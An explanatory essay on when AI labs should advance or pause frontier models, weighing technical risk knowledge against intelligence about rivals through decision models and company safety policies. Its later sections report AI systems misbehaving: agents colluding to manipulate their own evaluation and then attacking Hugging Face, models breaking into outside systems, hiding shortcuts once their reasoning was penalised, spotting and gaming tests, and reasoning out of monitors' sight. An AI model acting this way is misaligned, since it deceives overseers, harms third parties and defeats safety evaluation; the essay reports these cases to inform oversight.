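# Technical risk knowledge versus intelligence about rivals in AI development decisions

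## One decision, two kinds of knowledge

Companies that build the most capable AI systems regularly have to choose whether to train, use internally or release a more capable system now or later. A choice to take one of these steps now rather than later is an advance decision. The choice depends largely on how likely the step is to cause serious harm and how soon a competitor could take the same step. Different people tend to have the evidence on these two matters, so who should decide depends partly on what each of them knows.

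A hypothetical lab has just finished a model well ahead of anything on sale. Its safety staff estimate a 4% chance of serious harm if the lab uses the model now, and 1% if it does six more months of safety work first. If the nearest rival is a year behind, waiting costs the lab revenue and delays the benefits to users, but the lab finishes its safety work six months before the rival catches up. If the rival is two months behind, it will have a comparable system for the last four of those six months. If it uses that system with weaker safeguards, the public faces a risk of at least 4% whatever the first lab does. The right choice may therefore differ between the two cases, even though the test results are the same.

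If the rival is still two months behind, the case for a pause depends on the danger. If the current chance of harm is one in ten thousand, six months of safety work can remove almost no risk, and the lab would give up its lead for a trivial gain. If the chance is 30%, going ahead to keep that lead is very hard to defend, and the lab has strong reason to want the rival to stop as well.

Labs faced versions of this choice throughout the second half of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1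 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Two months later, Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is a good reason to count internal use as an advance decision in its own right.

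Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, makes one commitment that depends on both kinds of knowledge. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but makes no firm promise to do so. It also concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether the conditions for this delay are met.

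### The terms and the parties

Technical risk knowledge is evidence about how likely a given AI system or step is to cause serious harm, and why. It includes test results, records of a model's behaviour in training, and incident reports. Mills describes models that learn to game the rewards they receive in training, bypassing safety guardrails if cheating earns a higher score. Developers need to understand that mechanism, not just the failure rate, to guess what more training of the same kind will do.

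Rival intelligence is evidence, from open or secret sources, about how close competing labs or states are to the same capability. The usual summary is the lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, generally given in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China in AI research at a few months, but argues that the real advantage is in computing power, where the ratio is about nine to one. If that is right, the United States could use some of its lead for safety work and regain it later, a possibility that the number of months alone doesn't show.

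Private information is relevant evidence, on any subject, that one party has and another lacks. For example, a lab may have private information about a competitor, and a government may have private information about a danger. Knowledge of how risky a *rival's* model is counts as technical risk knowledge, even though getting it may require espionage methods.

A decision right is the recognised power to say yes or no to an advance decision. Its holder may have neither kind of knowledge. OpenAI held this right over GPT-6.1 Astra and said no. The law and policy journal Just Security notes that existing rules require makers of general-purpose models to reduce cybersecurity risks but don't specify by how much, so each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set the pace of development, and points out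 that Anthropic was winning the race while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

The parties involved have overlapping roles. Labs train the models and run most of the early tests, but people within a lab can disagree about the risks. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Labs also compete with one another. Intelligence agencies collect evidence on foreign programmes, much of it secret. Government testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examine models for danger. They belong to the state, but their expertise resembles a lab's. Political leaders can pass laws or issue orders, but they depend on others for nearly everything they know about the technical risks or about rivals. Private evaluators may also become important. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside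 evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and he wants governments to require the same of its competitors.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a well-known account of how a group of decision-makers can go wrong under uncertainty. In its model, any one of several agents can take an initiative that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, but none knows the initiative's true value, so each estimates it with some random error. If each agent acts whenever her own estimate is positive, the most optimistic agent determines what the group does. With enough agents, somebody will almost always be optimistic enough to go ahead with a bad idea.

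In the model the true value is V*, and each agent sees V* plus an independent error drawn from a distribution F. When V* is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly thinks it positive is 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − F(−V*)^N. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so that going ahead would be a clear mistake. The formula and its assumptions then give these results:

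| Who decides | Chance that the harmful step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 16% |
| Any one of five agents | 58% |
| A majority of five agents | 3% |
| Five agents who act on the average of their estimates | 1% |

The trouble in this example comes entirely from the rule that one yes is enough. No party is greedy, reckless or inclined to optimism, and none is biased, in the sense that each chooses what would be best overall given the evidence it has. This distinguishes the curse from the prisoner's dilemma, the usual picture of an AI race, in which each lab gains by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed down. Better information removes the curse but not a prisoner's dilemma.

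If any one of the five can instead block a step whose true value is +1, the chance that this good step fails is also 58%. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

They propose several remedies. Before anyone acts, the agents can pool all their evidence by sharing their data and reasoning, rather than combining only their verdicts. They can also vote or leave the choice to a single member. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the error in the example from 58% to 16%. An agent who can do none of this can still require a higher estimate before she acts. For four agents, under particular assumptions about their prior beliefs, the best threshold is an estimate of 1 rather than 0. In the example above, that threshold cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from about one-half to about 9%.

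The curse depends on agents who take their own estimates at face value. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later reply, works through what happens when they do not. Suppose there are five agents, the odds that the step is good are even at the start, and each agent's impression is right three times in four. One of them has a favourable impression. Her choice makes a difference only if the other four hold back, and if they hold back because their impressions were unfavourable, the evidence stands at four to one against her. The chance that the step is good is then 1 in 28. A careful agent reasons this way and hesitates. (She cannot simply refuse every time, since the others would reason likewise and their silence would then tell her nothing. In equilibrium the agents act on a good impression only some of the time.)

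That reasoning applies poorly to the leader in a technology race. Other labs' inaction is evidence only if they could have acted and chose not to. When one lab reaches a capability first, its competitors may not have used such a model simply because they don't have one. Their inaction therefore doesn't give the lab a second opinion, and by the time they can offer one, the lab may have already made its decision.

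How much the curse matters in practice depends on what checks come between the first approval and any harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often make the curse harmless. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the problem. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of enormous harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. The point seems especially strong for internal use of a new model, since the lab may be both the first and the last to judge it.

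### Unequal and mismatched information

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) comes close to applying this model directly to labs and governments, and warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It also suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Such officials may judge the danger correctly but go ahead because of what they believe about a rival, which is a different failure from the one in the model.

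Bostrom and colleagues give an example of the difference. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could set off a chain reaction, and with it an explosion of unprecedented power. He resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, the physics was the same, but he now thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and thereby set off the British atomic project. Rotblat understood the physics about as well as anyone alive, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

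The published model cannot represent this, because all its agents estimate a single value and have the same distribution of errors. The model extends easily to agents of unequal accuracy. Suppose one agent's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and another's have a standard deviation of 2. When the true value is −1, the more accurate agent misjudges its sign 2% of the time and the less accurate one 31%. With unequal information of this kind, one agent is better informed, and if only one party can decide and neither is biased, that agent should have the decision right.

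Information is mismatched when the parties see different quantities. A lab's tests of its own model reveal nothing about a competitor's training run, and a satellite photograph of a foreign data centre cannot show whether a model deceives its overseers. In a deliberately crude example, the value of going ahead is the sum of two independent parts, one set by the danger and the other by the rivals. Each part is as likely to favour going ahead as to count against it. The lab knows only the first part and the government only the second, but each knows its own part perfectly.

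If the two parts vary equally widely, each party acting alone makes the right choice 75% of the time. If the danger part varies twice as widely as the other, the lab is right 85% of the time and the government 65%. These figures are reversed if the other part varies twice as widely. Which party is better placed therefore depends on which quantity is more uncertain, and that can change from one model to the next. When the parts vary equally, 75% is also the most either party can achieve alone. The lab in this example already knows everything about its own part, so the government's evidence would improve its choices but a larger safety team would not.

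Majority voting is less attractive here. It does well in the original model because independent errors cancel out, but five labs that all lack the same fact about a foreign programme will tend to make the same mistake, and they would outvote the one agency that has the fact.

Formal work on AI races tends to need both quantities, though real decisions about whether to advance don't simply add them together. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, whether a pause is a state's best reply to its rival depends jointly on the capability gap and the risk of catastrophe.

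### The common premise

Discussions of who should control advanced AI often start from the idea that labs understand the danger and governments understand the rivals. This is plausible, because labs build the systems and see them fail, while governments have satellites, intercepts and spies. Anthropic has admitted that it will often be unable to tell whether it leads. That is consistent with this view of governments, but it shows only that a lab may know too little about its competitors, not that any government knows more.

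The premise that labs know more about the danger and governments know more about rivals is two claims, and both still need testing. Both are comparative, so labs could know more than governments about the danger and still know very little. Mills found insiders divided over whether the problem of controlling the most advanced models can be solved at all. If nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger, moving the right to decide between labs and governments won't produce one. It's also possible that only one of the claims is true. If labs had the better evidence on rivals as well, they would know more than governments on both subjects, and the case for giving governments a say would have to rest on the labs' bias.

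## How danger and rivals' progress combine in a decision

A party that had both kinds of knowledge would still need a way to combine them. The lab in the earlier example can use a new model now or spend six more months on safety work first. The simplest way to compare these options is to put every outcome on one scale, with a loss of 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for a safe success. The expected loss from going ahead now is then p0, the chance that the model in its present state causes a catastrophe.

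Waiting can end in two ways. With probability 1 − q, no rival reaches the same capability during the pause, and the lab goes ahead at a lower risk, p1. With probability q, a rival gets there first. The rival may then cause a catastrophe itself, with probability pR. If it doesn't, the lab and its country still lose something by coming second, and L is the size of that loss as a fraction of a catastrophe. This gives:

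Cost of waiting = (1 − q)p1 + q[pR + (1 − pR)L]

The part in square brackets is the full cost of losing the race, which can be shortened to R. Waiting is the better choice when it costs less than p0, and that happens when:

q < (p0 − p1) / (R − p1)

The numerator of the fraction is the risk that the safety work removes, and the denominator is how much worse it is to lose the race than to finish the safety work and go ahead.

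Suppose the present risk is 10%, safety work would cut it to 4%, the rival's risk is 15%, and L is 0.20. The expected loss from losing the race is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.32, and the lab should wait if the chance that the rival gets there first is below 0.06/0.28, or about 21%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the inputs.

| Inputs | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| Starting example | 21% |
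| The lab's present risk is 20% | 57% |
| The lab's present risk is 20% and the rival's is 30% | 40% |
| All three risks double, including the risk after safety work | 33% |
| L is 0 (a safe rival success costs nothing) | 55% |
| L is 1 (a safe rival success is as bad as a catastrophe) | 6% |

Technical risk knowledge affects both sides of the comparison, the risk from the lab's own model and the risk from the rival's. A lab that discovers its model is twice as dangerous as it thought has a much stronger reason to wait only if the problem is specific to that model. If the rival trains its systems in the same way, the discovery also raises the expected harm if the rival wins, which cancels part of the reason for waiting.

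Intelligence about rivals affects the decision through q, so an estimated lead in months must be converted into a probability. Suppose analysts estimate that the rival is nine months behind, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of four months. The rival then has about a 23% chance of catching up within a six-month pause, which is just over the threshold in the starting example. If better intelligence cuts the standard deviation to two months, the chance falls to about 7% and the lab should wait, even though the estimated lead is still nine months.

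Neither technical risk knowledge nor intelligence about rivals determines L, which is a judgement about how bad the world would be if the rival had won safely. Much of the public argument in 2026 was about this number. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not join it, and said that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters". That amounts to setting L close to 1. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing at all costs seems absurd once you grasp the stakes, which is a claim about p0. Bessent and Pachocki could agree on every fact about Chinese progress and still disagree about what to do.

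The formula leaves out a lot, including the benefits users lose during a pause. It also assumes the race ends as soon as somebody succeeds. If a beaten rival would still launch its own system half the time, at the same 15% risk, winning protects the public less, and the threshold in the starting example rises to about 27%. If the present risk is above R, waiting is better however close the rival is, because going ahead would be worse than losing.

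### What a pause buys

The reasoning so far depends on six months of safety work reducing the risk. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had almost nothing relevant to study. He thinks current models offer a great deal to study, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, p0 − p1 was once close to zero and has since become large.

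*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a scenario where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% and the leader is 12 months ahead. If the leader spends the whole lead on a pause and moves its research computing power to safety, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual and the chance of catastrophe falls to 27%. Pausing later in development lowers it to 30%. A later pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from earlier models would have gone out of date.

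A pause also has its own risk, since existing systems can do harm while researchers are learning. In the same analysis, a pause lowers the overall chance of catastrophe only if it removes more future danger than the world faces in the meantime. The scenario's figures are assumptions, but they show how much the answer can change. If the formula uses 75% and 27%, the rival is as dangerous as the leader, and L is still 0.20, waiting is better unless the rival is more than 91% likely to get there first.

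Safety work probably brings diminishing returns, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes in its model of two competing states. Suppose that in the starting example, the first three months of safety work cut the risk from 10% to 6% and the next three cut it from 6% to 4%. The first three months are worth waiting if the rival has less than a 15% chance of getting there in that time. The next three are worth waiting only if its chance of getting there during those months is below 7%. A lab should therefore decide on a long pause in stages, using fresh evidence about its rivals at each stage.

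A pause can also reveal how large p0 is. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks in August on the latest models it intended to deploy. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for evidence that they behaved as intended. Such tests might show that the large run is safe to start or that it should never start. The formula treats p0 as known, so it understates the value of such a pause. OpenAI acknowledges great cost and delay, but its account gives only safety reasons for the pause and does not discuss how close any competitor was.

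### What each party's evidence is worth

Evidence is valuable to a decision-maker only if it could change what they do. In the starting example, a lab gains nothing by learning that the chance of a rival getting there first is 5% rather than 15%, because it would wait in both cases, but it gains a lot by learning that the chance is 30%, which would change its decision. Economists measure the value of information as the improvement in the expected result from choosing with the evidence rather than without it.

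This lets us compare a lab that knows only the danger with an intelligence agency that knows only the rival's position. Suppose the danger is either low or high and the rival is either close or far behind, with all four combinations equally likely. The table gives the payoff from advancing relative to waiting, which always scores 0.

| | Rival close | Rival far behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | +10 | −2 |
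| **High risk** | −4 | −14 |

Somebody with no further information would wait, because advancing loses 2.5 on average. A lab advances when it sees low risk, for an average gain of 4, and waits when it sees high risk. Low risk comes up half the time, so the lab's expected result is 2. The agency advances when it sees a close rival, for an average gain of 3, and its expected result is 1.5. If the lab and the agency pool their evidence, they advance only when the risk is low and the rival is close, and their expected result is 2.5.

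The lab is better placed here, but changing one payoff in the table reverses this without changing what either party knows. Suppose advancing when the risk is low and the rival is far behind loses 8 rather than 2, perhaps because an early release would show a struggling competitor which methods work. The lab still advances whenever the risk is low, but its expected result falls to 0.5. The agency never advances against a distant rival, so it still gets 1.5, and the pooled result is still 2.5.

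The agency can do better in this second case even with imperfect evidence. If it is wrong about the rival one time in ten, its expected result is 0.8, still more than the 0.5 of a lab that is never wrong about the danger. In the original case, the same error rate would leave the agency with about 0.95, well below the lab's 2. So one has to ask which mistake would do more harm, as well as which party has the more accurate evidence. The more harmful mistake may differ between a public release and a secret training run.

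The example also shows how much sharing evidence is worth. The agency's evidence is worth 0.5 to the lab in the original case and 2 in the altered one. The lab's evidence is worth 1 to the agency in both. If sharing secrets has drawbacks, it may therefore be worthwhile for some decisions and not for others.

### The Manhattan Trap

So far the danger and the loss from coming second have been separate numbers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two are linked for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that the beliefs that make a race to build it seem necessary also make the race extremely dangerous. They take two premises from those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this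 and put their own survival first.

If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, it must be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that sees such a system coming therefore has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, but a project that size is hard to conceal because it uses so much power, equipment and skilled labour. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Espionage by the rival doesn't help the leader either, because the rival keeps up if it succeeds and has more reason to attack if it fails.

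They also think that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states would see the leader pulling away and could catch up or interfere. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires very rapid improvement, which would also leave researchers the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country. That could destroy the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

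In the cost formula, this means that anyone who raises L to 1 must also change the risks. With L at 1 and the other starting figures unchanged, the lab should wait only if the rival has less than a 6% chance of getting there first. But suppose the same military assumption implies that going ahead now carries a 50% chance of disaster, and that slower work could reduce it to 20%. The threshold then rises to about 38%.

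The best reply is that a state has little reason to hold back if the world will face the same danger whoever builds the system. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe such a case. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. A state that puts its own survival first goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. This result depends heavily on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. If a safe Chinese success were only a fifth as bad as loss of control, and China also had a 10% chance of losing control, the expected harm would be about 0.06 from holding back and 0.10 from going ahead, on a scale where loss of control counts as 1.

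Katzke and Futerman answer that restraint by one state can change what the other does. They describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will race. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. They maintain that the argument holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, but each state then needs more trust in the other. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Judging that likelihood requires evidence about a rival's intentions, which is harder to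 get than evidence about its data centres.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2026), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, count the returns that states earn on AI investment along the way, which can make racing worthwhile even if the final prize is too dangerous to want. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but dispute it, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, q depends on what the leader does. In the starting example, a pause would be justified if it lowered the rival's chance of getting there first from 30% to 20%.

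A state can also want a lead without believing that it would bring a decisive military advantage. In its two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that they should protect their advantage in computing power. The trap is a much weaker objection to this view, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their argument succeeds against anyone who believes that losing would be catastrophic and winning would be fairly safe. It doesn't show that a state should stop alone when it has good evidence that its rival will continue.

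### When self-interest favours stopping

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a more exact account of when a selfish state would stop. In its model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of being first, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of superintelligence. A state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control reduces both states' payoffs by C. How much the loser suffers from the other's safe win depends on W, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all.

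The result also depends on how predictable the contest is. If it is highly predictable, even a small advantage nearly decides it, so cutting corners helps a great deal. The model uses C for how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is. In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, with the predictability setting (σ) at 0.1, the model's formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best to match its rival, so pausing together and racing together are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races.

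These thresholds can be restated using the earlier formula. If a safe win counts as a loss of 0 and a catastrophe as a loss of 1, the loss from coming second, L, is W/(1 + C). A state should therefore join a pausing rival if L is below about 0.39, and pause whatever the rival does if L is below about 0.10. In the starting example, L is 0.20, so the state should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too.

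A less predictable contest makes stopping more attractive. If σ is 0.2, the thresholds for C fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, and a state with L at 0.20 should pause even against a rival that races. A smaller prize has the same effect. If σ is 0.1 again and W is 0.7, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

A large lead makes the two states' interests diverge. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both took the same approach, in an otherwise unchanged winner-takes-all contest with σ at 0.1. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The state behind does best to race, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Good intelligence about a weak rival could therefore persuade the leader to pause without getting the rival to pause too.

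The model favours pausing by assuming that a pause removes the whole risk. Its 15% figure comes from surveys that asked AI researchers for their odds of very bad outcomes, but not about the danger of one state's programme run at racing speed. No safety test can measure C, which depends on how much people value survival and political independence. The model does show that racing isn't automatically in a state's interest, even when its rival refuses to stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models profit-seeking firms, tied competitors pause if their capabilities are not too far above what safety measures can handle, but race beyond that point, so an opportunity to stop may not last.

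### Competitor clauses in company safety rules

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that intense competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI now both allow for this pressure in their safety rules by making some of their obligations depend on what competitors do.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. It explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In the cost formula, this worry is that q and pR are both high. Anthropic adds that this situation had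 not yet arisen.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into High, which requires adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical, which also requires them during development. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, and in August the company said it would revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first Critical model because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

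The table lists the main clauses. The Anthropic entries come from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. The first two apply only to models that meet the policy's "highly capable" standard.

| Clause | What the company must know about competitors | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model | It delays until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
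| Anthropic: careful competitors | "Strong evidence" that all competitors who have or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | It matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction, and delays until it can |
| Anthropic: a better safeguard elsewhere | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
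| OpenAI: marginal risk | It can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own safeguards, under three conditions |

OpenAI's three conditions are that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that the company announces it publicly, and that its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's, with information to back this up. The clause applies only to something a competitor has already done, so even good evidence that a rival will catch up next month does not trigger it. OpenAI therefore needs to know how capable and well protected its rivals' existing systems are, more than how fast those rivals are advancing. Outsiders can test some of this when a model is released publicly, but if a competitor uses it only internally, they would probably need a leak, a spy or the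 competitor's cooperation.

Under another part of the same framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It relies on a review of those deployments and any public evidence about their safeguards, so a competitor's behaviour can influence the judgement without the rigorous confirmation that the marginal-risk clause requires.

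Anthropic's clauses require broader knowledge. To establish that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, the company must rule out secret projects as well as known ones, and must forecast their progress. This is the most demanding kind of intelligence about rivals. The clause on careful competitors also requires Anthropic to know which competitors are close and to judge whether each can contain the danger. That judgment requires technical risk knowledge about other companies' systems.

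A lack of evidence about competitors has opposite effects at the two companies. If OpenAI cannot confirm what a competitor has done, it cannot use the marginal-risk clause, and its safeguards stay where they are. If Anthropic cannot tell whether a competitor is close, its firm commitment to delay does not apply. An intelligence agency with convincing evidence that no foreign programme was close could help bring that commitment into force by sharing what it knew, provided that Anthropic's American competitors were also well behind.

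## What labs and governments know about the danger

Labs have much more raw evidence about their own systems than governments do. A lab can study a model for months before outsiders know it exists. It has records of the model's behaviour throughout training and knows which safeguards failed along the way. Its staff also form judgements that nobody writes down, such as which kinds of task a model is likely to cheat on.

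A training mistake at Google shows why the records matter. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run in which Google, while penalising a model for taking shortcuts, accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning, the working notes it produces before answering. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone with only the finished model could easily have mistaken its cleaner notes for better behaviour, but Google could trace the change to the penalty.

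Labs can also search their own records on a scale that nobody else can, though they can still miss a serious incident for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

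Outsiders often learn about the danger months late, and sometimes labs do too. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises a November letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) to the prime minister. By this account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) was still reporting new details of the agents' cooperation in mid-August. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

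Staff opinion is the hardest of this evidence for outsiders to get. In November, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these employees have presumably seen results that no regulator has, so their doubts deserve weight. But anonymous doubts don't include failure rates, and outsiders can't easily tell how many colleagues disagree.

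### Why labs' own evidence falls short

Most safety tests put a model in a staged situation and record what it does. The results are a good guide only if the model would act the same way in a real situation. AISI reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). According to ai-monitor, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised AISI's tests in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise them.

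If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, a lab could lose much of its safety evidence. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no serious misbehaviour. If the model behaves the same way everywhere, the lab can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs and the lab trusts only the other 40, it can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 7%.

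That reading is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model flagged 43% of transcripts as ones where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous. Nobody can correct the results without that estimate.

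A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise, retrieving hidden data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's notes mention a simulation.

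Those notes are becoming less informative. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing down any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40 minutes. Models can therefore do more of their thinking without writing anything that people could read.

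There is also too much material for people to check. ai-monitor says that about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform and that people read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 logs that automated monitoring flags. The same post reports that AI models now lead 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Labs' advantage has depended partly on employing the people who built the systems, and it could shrink as those people do less of the building. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that such faster AI progress could outpace the ability to assess risks.

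The labs' published conclusions reflect these limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to August, sets out a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The argument rests partly on the company's experience with earlier models, but Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make that experience a poor guide. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the recent incidents had made the company less certain.

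Changing the assessment was reasonable, but a decision-maker cannot get the p0 for the cost formula from either word. Some people might call both a 0.01% risk and a 4% risk low, although the two can justify different decisions.

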